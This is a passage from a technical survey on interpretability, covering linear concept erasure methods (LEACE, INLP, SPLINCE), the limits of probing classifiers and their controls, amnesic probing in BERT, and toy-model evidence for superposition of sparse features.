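−p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀) = −Cov(h, z)

If the class means differ, the gradient isn't zero, so a small step in the direction m₁ − m₀ gives a classifier with lower loss than the constant guess. The formula also implies that the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal. Similar reasoning applies to labels with more than two classes.

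An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) therefore erases the concept linearly exactly when its linear part sends Cov(h, z) to zero. Many maps do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, where Σ now stands for the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses replace the inverses. P projects orthogonally onto the space spanned by W Cov(h, z). Read from right to left, the formula centres and whitens the activation, keeps only the part that correlates with the label, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from h. Belrose and colleagues prove that this map minimises the mean squared change for every distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance.

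For a label with two values, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [b · (h − μ)] a

with a = m₁ − m₀ and b = Σ⁻¹a / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a). LEACE thus uses two vectors. It estimates the concept with the probe vector b, and subtracts that multiple of a, the average shift between the classes. If the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, a points along its representation vector.

When Σ is the identity matrix, the two vectors have the same direction and LEACE becomes an ordinary projection. Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations along a concept's vector. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that when activations have mean zero and identity covariance, using steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE.

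### An example in two dimensions

Let the activation be h = (x₁, x₂) with x₁ = x₂ + z. The label z is now +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₂ is independent of z, with mean 0 and variance 1. (Belrose and colleagues use the same example with the coordinates swapped.) The activation can also be written as

h = z(1, 0) + x₂(1, 1)

The representation vector of z is (1, 0), and its probe vector is (1, −1) because x₁ − x₂ = z. The formula gives the same two vectors. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a points along (1, 0). The covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −1).

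LEACE therefore subtracts z(1, 0) and returns (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of z², which is 1. An orthogonal projection that deletes the direction (1, 0) returns (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2. Both results are independent of z, but the orthogonal projection also deletes the part of x₁ that came from x₂. LEACE keeps this part because x₂ is still available in the other coordinate.

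INLP, by contrast, deletes both directions in this example if x₂ varies continuously and without limit. Only a classifier with the probe vector (1, −1) then predicts z without error, so the first round deletes that direction. Both coordinates become x₂ + z/2, which still contains z, so a second round has to delete the only direction left.

| Map | Result | Mean squared change | Class means equal? |
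|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection, deleting (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 2 | Yes |
| INLP, one round | (x₂ + z/2, x₂ + z/2) | ½ | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | Yes |

INLP needs two rounds and erases the whole activation, even though a single vector represents z. This happens because INLP deletes the probe vector, while making the class means equal requires deleting the difference between them. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies, and the "dozens to hundreds" of gender directions may largely result from the method.

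### Why successful erasure proves little

LEACE succeeds on any labelled data. A label with two values has only one difference between class means, so LEACE needs to delete at most one direction. With c classes, it needs to delete at most c − 1. These limits hold even for randomly assigned labels, so the small size of the erased subspace comes from the number of classes and is not evidence about the network.

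The concept could even be stored in a completely nonlinear way. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product. Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE does not change the activations, and no linear classifier can separate the classes. Multiplying the two coordinates still gives the concept without error.

The guarantee is also about average loss, and a linear score can still be informative by other measures. Suppose one class always has activation 0, while the other has activation 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a threshold of ½ classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this objection for AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, which is 90% in this example.

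Two groups can also have equal means across a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. For example, gender might shift the activations of nurses one way and those of surgeons the other way, so that the overall means for men and women are equal. This may have happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of short biographies in BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often it recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Every linear score still had the same average for men and women overall, but not necessarily among nurses.

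Nonlinear probes are a harder test of erasure. In the two-dimensional example they would also fail, since (x₂, x₂) is independent of z. We would expect the same whenever a concept has one direction and is independent of the other features. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the word vectors after INLP, it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. So when one nonlinear probe fails, another may still succeed.

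The 85% doesn't refute linear storage either. Words about fashion and childcare may be associated with women, and words about war and sport with men. If each of these topics has its own direction, a nonlinear probe can detect the topics and predict gender from them, even after gender's own direction is removed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, and in the worst case a network could encrypt the concept.

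### What a probe score measures

All these tests rely on probes, and a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to how the network works. If a set of words has linearly independent vectors, a linear probe can assign those words any labels. A space with several hundred dimensions can hold several hundred such vectors, and a few hundred common words make up a large share of ordinary text.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigns each word a random part-of-speech tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on the random ones. On part-of-speech tagging,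 linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer them.

Selectivity has its own problems. A control task's random labels depend only on the word, so an activation that identifies the word also determines its label. Selectivity assumes instead that the activations can't contain the labels and that only the probe can learn them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after a probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real part-of-speech tags. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, while other tests suggested that it was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks are unlike language. They give "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is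 pure memorisation.

Another baseline runs the same probe, with the real labels, on a copy of the network with random weights. The random network has learned nothing about grammar, but its activations usually still depend on the input word, so the probe can often guess the part of speech. The difference between the probe's scores on the trained and random networks is a better measure of what training contributed than the score on the trained network alone.

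The most useful control depends on the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will restore the right answer. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the step. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

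Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a model encodes a property. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention that changes its behaviour.

### Erasing a concept from a working model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for such a change in BERT. They used INLP to erase a linguistic property from the final activations, passed the result to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured how much accuracy fell. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed. The table gives their results for hidden words, the ones BERT learns to predict.

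| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 78.3% | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Grammatical role | 71.2% | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Named entities | 90.7% | 95 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

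A probe can detect the start of a phrase about as well as the broad part of speech, but removing the information about phrase starts hardly affects the predictions. In a parallel run with visible words, removing it even raised accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties in that run was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but they include clear cases of information that a probe can read and the final step doesn't need.

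The result for grammatical role is not evidence about grammar. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so nominally removing 820 directions leaves little or nothing, and removing random directions did exactly as much damage. The result for broad part of speech is much better evidence, because INLP lowered the score by 24 points and random removal lowered it by only 2.

The kind of errors BERT made is more convincing than their number. After part of speech was removed, its accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. It replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage would also lower accuracy, but it would less readily explain why BERT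 replaced so many more grammatical words with nouns and verbs.

Elazar and colleagues also gave the true property back to the model and retrained its last step. For the broad part of speech, accuracy recovered to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. They took the recovery as a sign that INLP had removed little else. But BERT originally had to guess the hidden word's part of speech, and this control supplied it. That help could compensate for the loss of unrelated information, so the recovery is weaker evidence than it seems.

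When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from an earlier layer, later layers often recovered much of it. When the words were visible and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Some of the information had survived in a form that linear probes couldn't read, or in the special marker tokens, which the researchers left unedited.

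Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with LEACE. To erase 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and classifiers could still predict part of speech better than chance. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE did little until layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11, so a conclusion about where a network uses a concept can depend on the erasure method.

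They then erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models. They fitted LEACE one layer at a time, starting with the first, because editing a layer changes the input to the next. They compared it with deleting a random subspace of the same rank, and with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an orthogonal projection that also makes the class means equal but ignores correlations between coordinates. The table shows the models' average prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

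| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, because random deletion barely changes the loss while LEACE more than doubles it for every model. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about part of speech, yet SAL's loss on LLaMA 7B is 1.5 bits higher. At least 1.5 bits of SAL's effect on that model therefore comes from damage to other information.

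After LEACE, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. That predictor ignores context, so the loss of part-of-speech information can't explain all of LEACE's effect. The edited activations may be so unlike those in training that later layers process them poorly. In early runs, LEACE sometimes made activations grow without limit, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend it with SAL to prevent this.

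Random deletion is also a fairly lenient control, because seventeen random directions out of several thousand contain a tiny share of the activations' variation, while the directions that separate parts of speech probably contain much more. A fairer control would delete a different concept whose class means differ by as much. The LEACE results make it likely that the models use directions related to part of speech, but they don't measure how much of the loss is due to part of speech itself.

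### Concepts that occur together

Even a well-matched control can't separate two concepts that usually appear together. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They study classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

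Suppose the first coordinate of an activation serves the main task and the second carries the concept. Two examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two without it lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1. The probe vector (1, 1) separates them with a larger margin, √2, so the probe uses both coordinates. INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which moves the examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin. A main classifier that used only the first coordinate can no longer distinguish these two examples, although it never used the concept.

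Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. One task was to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, with the presence of negation words as the concept. INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between concept and task that they tried. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers had relied on the concept. Stopping INLP early could make matters worse, since in a synthetic test a few rounds made a classifier that had ignored the concept sensitive to it.

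This is a serious objection to the INLP results, since parts of speech correlate with almost everything else in a sentence. It applies less directly to LEACE, which computes its directions from averages and trains no probe, but correlations still affect the result. Let the activation be (y, z), where the task label y and the concept z are each +1 or −1 and agree 80% of the time. The class means for z are then (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1). LEACE finds the right probe vector, (0, 1), but its output is (y − 0.6z, 0). When y and z agree, as they usually do, the first coordinate shrinks from ±1 to ±0.4. Its sign still matches y, but any noise in the activations would now cause more errors for a model that uses only y. Erasing a concept does similar damage to features whose directions overlap with the concept's, even if they are uncorrelated with it, which matters once many features share a space.

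*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (spelled SPLICE in an early version), a method meant to limit this damage. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between activation and concept zero. It also keeps the covariance between activation and task label unchanged, and it uses the map that changes the activations least while meeting both conditions. In the example, SPLINCE returns (y − 0.6z)/0.64 times the vector (1, 0.6). When y and z agree, the first coordinate is ±0.625 instead of ±0.4.

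SPLINCE's improvement comes from rescaling, not from recovering lost information. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of projection matters mainly when the rest of the model stays fixed, as in amnesic probing. In that case, SPLINCE should have fewer side effects, but only on task labels that the researcher chose to protect.

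*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) drops the linearity assumption and bounds how much information can survive if no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. It assumes finitely many possible activations, each belonging to exactly one class of the concept. The surviving information is then at most H(h | z), the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. Since the activation determines the concept, this equals H(h) − H(z). For a balanced concept with two values, H(z) is one bit, so perfect erasure could in principle remove only one bit of information.

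The bound isn't always attainable, but it applies whether the concept occupies one direction or a complicated nonlinear region. So even perfect erasure with little loss of information doesn't show that the concept was a direction. Maps that come close to the bound may also rearrange the activations in ways that later layers can't use. In that case, a drop in the model's performance after applying such a map would be weak evidence that the model had used the concept.

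## The case that sparse features share dimensions

Analogies and erasure can show that a concept has a direction, but both would work just as well if every concept had its own dimension. Supporting superposition requires evidence that directions outnumber dimensions and an explanation of why training would produce this arrangement. The first evidence came from ambiguous words, and the explanation came later from networks small enough to analyse completely.

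### Several senses in one word vector

The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but a word-vector model gives it only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum:

w_tie ≈ α₁w_tie1 + α₂w_tie2 + α₃w_tie3 + …

Here w_tie1 is the vector the clothing sense would have if someone had labelled every use of "tie" by hand and trained a separate vector for each sense. The weight α₁ is the share of uses with this sense.

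The argument depends on a link between a word's vector and its contexts. Under a simple model of how topics generate text, a word's vector can be computed by averaging the word vectors in each short window of text that contains it, averaging over all the windows, and multiplying the result by a matrix that is the same for every word. If a quarter of the windows around "tie" are about clothing, they contribute a quarter of the overall average. Multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums, so the same shares appear in the word's vector.

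Arora and colleagues tested the link by fitting the matrix on two thirds of the vocabulary, then using it to predict the remaining words' vectors from their context averages. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, compared with 0.58 for the context averages alone.

To test the weighted sum, they created artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words, replacing both members of each pair with one new token throughout Wikipedia, and training a vector for the token. With ten pairs, the average cosine between the token's vector and the predicted weighted sum of the pair's vectors was 0.91 for GloVe, a common type of word vector. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. But word frequencies are very uneven, so in many random pairs one word accounts for nearly all the uses. The token's vector would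 then resemble the more common word's vector, and the cosine could be high even if the exact weights were wrong. With ten pairs, the squared error was also 29% of the prediction's squared length, so the formula is only approximate.

Another test used real ambiguous words. It built a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's vector was to the span of its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. For a random vector and three sense vectors in 300 dimensions, it would be about √(3/300), or 0.1. A comparison with the senses of a different word would be stricter, because word vectors tend to share some components.

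None of these tests finds the senses without help. A single vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the vector for "tie" alone isn't enough to identify its parts. But the clothing part should also help to describe "shoe" and "jacket". Arora and colleagues therefore looked for one dictionary of directions to describe the whole vocabulary, using at most five for each word. This method, called sparse coding, alternates between choosing directions for each word and adjusting the directions to reduce the squared error. About 2,000 directions worked best in a space of 300 dimensions.

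The five directions for "tie" lie near words for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical cables and opera singers. Those for "spring" lie near words for the beginning of a period, car suspension, flowers, creeks and humid weather. The last one or two directions for a word are often mistakes, such as the opera direction for "tie".

The researchers also tested the directions against 200 ambiguous words with 704 dictionary senses. For each word, the program had to pick the true senses from a list of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would be correct about 18% of the time. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well as the program. But the program scored each sense using the word's whole vector as well as its directions, so the results don't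 come from the directions alone.

Sparse coding runs from different random starting points produced largely the same directions. Merging the dictionaries from two runs and removing duplicates left about as many directions as each had alone, which would be surprising if the vectors had no sparse structure. This agreement is better evidence than the count of 2,000 directions, because whoever runs sparse coding chooses how many it returns. About 100 of the directions had no clear meaning.

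A word's vector combines the word's senses because it averages over all its uses. Any two words merged into one token would be mixed in the same way, so this kind of sharing does not require training to find a special arrangement of features. A language model that reads "tie" in a sentence about shirts can represent only the relevant sense, so the question for such models is whether training itself packs features into fewer dimensions than there are features.

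### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to answer this. Its inputs are lists of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, h = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ, and then estimates every feature from h:

estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The probe vector of each feature is its own representation vector aᵢ, and bᵢ is now a constant, called the bias. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimise the average of

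L = the sum of Iᵢ (fᵢ − estimate of fᵢ)² over all features

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Nothing in the loss rewards or penalises overlapping directions as such.

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features that get a direction depends on sparsity. If every feature is always active, the two most important ones get orthogonal directions and the other three get none. At p = 0.2, the four most important features form two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1, all five features get directions, which form a pentagon.

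A network without the ReLU never benefits from storing extra features. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result of Saxe and colleagues to show that its loss then has two parts:

L ~ the sum of Iᵢ(1 − |aᵢ|²)² + the sum of Iⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j

The first part of the loss falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. For three features of importance 1 in a plane, dropping one and storing the other two at right angles gives a total loss of 1. Storing all three at 120° to each other does no better. Even at the length that minimizes the loss, |aᵢ|² = ⅔, the first part is ⅓ and the second is ⅔.

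The ReLU changes the second part. When p is small, most inputs that aren't empty have a single active feature. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the estimate of feature j is ReLU(aᵢ · aⱼ + bⱼ). A negative overlap causes no error when the bias is zero, because the ReLU turns it into 0. A negative bias can also remove the effect of a small positive overlap, but it distorts the estimates of active features.

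In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so each feature interferes with its neighbours. If all the vectors have squared length 1.45 and the biases are −0.45, a single active feature with value 1 is read as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a feature with value ½ is read as about 0.28. In the trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative biases and vectors slightly longer than 1, which is a compromise between interference and reading weak features too low.

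### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions show both what sharing gains and what it loses. Give them the directions used earlier for red, green and blue:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The three vectors aᵢ each have length one, and the dot product of any two is −½. The readout is ReLU(aᵢ · h), with no bias. If only f₁ is active, with value v, the three dot products are v, −v/2 and −v/2, so the readout returns v, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the readout is also exact when only f₂ or only f₃ is active.

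As with the colours, the readout gives only ½ for each of two active features with value 1, and 0 for each of three with equal values, because the three cancel.

If the features take only the values 0 and 1, the total squared error is ½ for two active features and 3 for all three. The average error is therefore

½ · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The triangle has two natural alternatives. Dropping one feature and always reporting its average gives an error of p(1 − p). Giving one feature its own dimension and storing the other two as opposites gives an error of 2p². At p = ⅓, all three arrangements have an error of 2/9. The triangle is best when p is below ⅓, and dropping a feature is best when p is above ⅓. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues, who expected an equilateral triangle to be the best way for three equally important sparse features to share a plane.

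Suppose a researcher erases the first feature by deleting the direction a₁, which sets the first coordinate of every activation to zero. LEACE would make the same edit if the features were independent and equally common, because the activations would then vary equally in every direction. The remaining vectors become (0, √3/2) and (0, −√3/2), which are opposites.

| Features with value 1 | h | Readings of f₁, f₂, f₃ | h after erasure | Readings of f₂, f₃ after erasure |
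|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |
| f₂ | (−½, √3/2) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, √3/2) | ¾, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, 0 | (0, √3/2) | ¾, 0 |
| f₂ and f₃ | (−1, 0) | 0, ½, ½ | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |

Multiplying the new readings by 4/3 corrects the estimate of f₂ or f₃ when only one of them is active. But their joint activity, which was readable before, now produces the same activation as an empty input, so no readout, however complicated, can tell the two apart. Even after the correction, the total error on f₂ and f₃ rises from p²(1 + p) to 2p², almost doubling when p is small.

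The erased feature was independent of the two that were damaged, so the damage comes entirely from sharing dimensions. It is large here because deleting one direction removes half of the dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional space, deleting one direction would remove, on average, a thousandth of a random vector's squared length.

### Dropping, sharing or dedicating a dimension

The features in the triangle were equally important. To see how importance matters, Elhage and colleagues gave the toy model two features and one dimension. The first feature had importance 1, and they varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10. The trained model can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

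Calculating the losses for vectors of length one shows where each option wins. A dropped feature costs its importance times its variance, which is p/3 − p²/4 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active. Each estimate is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. Sharing therefore costs (1 + I)p²/6, and it beats dropping the second feature when

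p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For equally important features, this means p must be below 4/7. If either feature is only a tenth as important as the other, p must be below 0.16, and the less important feature is the one to drop if they don't share. Sparse features can therefore share a dimension even when one is much more important than the other.

At the boundary, the two arrangements have equal loss but are quite different, so the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity or importance crosses the boundary. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found it in trained networks as well as in the formulas.

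### Fractions of a dimension

To study larger arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself with a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |aᵢ|² / the sum of (âᵢ · aⱼ)² over all features j, including i

where âᵢ is aᵢ rescaled to length one. The denominator counts how many features share the direction of feature i. If all vectors have length one, a feature orthogonal to the rest has D = 1/1 = 1. A feature with one opposite has D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In the triangle, each feature has two neighbours with a dot product of −½, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

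| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

In each row, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. As sparsity varied, dimensionality in the trained networks clustered at these fractions, though it could have taken any value between 0 and 1. Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

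Many of the shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their mutual repulsion. The connection comes from the interference term in the loss. If a fixed number of equally important features all have unit vectors and zero biases, minimising the loss on inputs with one active feature means spreading points on a sphere so that few of them have positive overlaps.

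Larger arrangements often divide into smaller ones in orthogonal subspaces. For example, five points can form a triangle with one point above it and one below. The three features in the triangle have D = ⅔ and the other two have D = ½, so the total is 3, the number of dimensions. The features in the triangle don't interfere with the other two, which limits how many errors can accumulate on one input.

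The shapes are less regular when features differ. Elhage and colleagues started with five feature directions in a pentagon and varied how often one feature was active. When it became more common, the other directions moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement was two opposite pairs, with no direction for the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so a trained network may not have the best geometry for its data. Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model.

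### Why sparsity makes sharing worthwhile

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains why features so often get a whole dimension or nothing. A feature's capacity C is the same fraction as its dimensionality, and the capacities of all features can add up to at most d, the number of dimensions. In the best division, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever of the features that share dimensions received it.

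Such a division requires diminishing returns. When each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If returns increase instead, it is better to give one feature its full capacity before giving any to another, so every feature's capacity is either 0 or 1 and there is no superposition.

Scherlis and colleagues found the dividing line in a model that computes something from its features instead of just storing them. The network has to output a weighted sum of the squares of the features, with d neurons that each square their input. The weight v of a feature measures its importance. The features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their kurtosis κ is the average of their fourth power. Kurtosis is high if a variable is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. Solving the model for the best vector lengths shows how fast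 the loss falls as a feature's capacity C grows:

2 [(κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)C + 2)]²

Features can share dimensions if κ is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, because the denominator then grows with C and returns diminish. When κ is below 3, returns increase and features never share dimensions.

Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly over an interval centered on zero, its kurtosis κ is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Sparsity also allows features that differ more in importance to share dimensions. In this model, the most important feature that shares dimensions can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one. That factor is only 1.3 at p = 0.5, but about 90 at p = 0.01.

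The threshold of 3 is specific to this model, but the general pattern doesn't seem to be. Scherlis and colleagues trained versions of both toy models with three different nonlinear functions. They found that dense features jump suddenly between no capacity and a full dimension, while sparse features have a region in between where they share dimensions.

Sparsity encourages sharing in both models, but the geometry of the sharing depends on the details of the network. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, features often fall into small groups that don't interfere with each other. In the quadratic model, all the features that share form one large group, and each can overlap with many others. This matters for interpretability because it is possible to choose axes that each mix only a few features when the groups are small, but not when there is one large group.

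### Many features at once

A language model presumably has far more features than the toy networks that produce neat polygons. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) solved the toy model for a very large number of features that are equally common and equally important. In trained networks with up to 8,192 features, the individual overlaps stopped mattering. All features had nearly the same vector length and bias, and the interference from the many small overlaps behaved like normally distributed noise.

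The noise can't be arbitrarily small. For vectors of length one, the variance of the interference in each reading is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/d − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature. The second is the smallest sum of squared overlaps that a feature can have with the others, if that sum is the same for every feature. For three features in a plane, this minimum is 3/2 − 1 = ½, which the triangle achieves.

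Cowsik and colleagues also built a set of weights by hand that reaches this minimum. These weights form an intricate pattern like a Persian rug's, while the trained weights look random, but the two sets have almost exactly the same loss. For large networks, this weakens the idea that regular shapes make superposition efficient.

Their formula for the loss shows how well sharing can work. Let r = d/n be the number of dimensions per feature, and let p be the average share of features that are active. If r is much smaller than p, the error per feature is proportional to p, about the same as if the network stored nothing. If r is much larger than p, the error falls to about p²/r, apart from logarithmic factors. Sharing therefore works well once the dimensions clearly outnumber the active features, even if there are far fewer dimensions than features in total.

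Replacing the ReLU with another function applied to each reading separately can't improve on p²/r by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because the noise has already destroyed part of the information in each reading. A readout that uses all the dimensions together, as in compressed sensing, can do better.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that a network doesn't always represent every feature, even if all of them are identical. They trained toy models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. At small widths, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length. More features were represented as the width increased, until all of them were. Even before that point, the models always represented more features than they had dimensions.

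The split follows from comparing two losses. Let k be the average number of active features. Dropping a feature adds a loss proportional to k/n, whatever the width d. Representing it together with all the others adds a loss proportional to (k²/(dn)) log(n/k), which falls as d grows. The two losses are comparable when d is around k log(n/k), and Guo and colleagues found the transition at widths that follow this rule, up to a constant factor.

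Suppose a network has 10,000 dimensions and a million features, of which 100 are active on average. Their formulas then give an average error only about 5% as large as if the network stored nothing. If some features are more common than others, the common ones get more of the space and the rarest are the last to get a vector. Representing every feature then takes more dimensions than if all were equally common, but the loss for a given number of dimensions is lower.

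These results make a strong case that training should produce superposition if a network benefits from storing many rare, separate features. The toy models assume this condition, since their loss rewards storing every feature and their data are built from independent features. Evidence from trained models is needed to determine whether language supplies such features and whether a language model benefits from storing them separately.

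### Signs of sharing in trained networks

The last step of a language model uses tens of thousands of tokens, each with its own unembedding vector, in a space of a few thousand dimensions. This is also an extreme case of sparsity, because only one token comes next. However, having more token vectors than dimensions doesn't mean having more features than dimensions. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, for example, eight attributes with orthogonal directions are enough to give 256 words distinct vectors.

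Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied language models with probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. They found that combinations of neurons in early layers represent compound words such as "social security", and that the individual neurons also respond to many unrelated word combinations. Superposition predicts this for features that are numerous and rare. Compound words far outnumber the neurons in a layer, and two compound words almost never occur at the same position.

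This evidence falls short of proof. A handful of compound words doesn't show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Rotated directions can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition, as in Shi and colleagues' 45-degree example.

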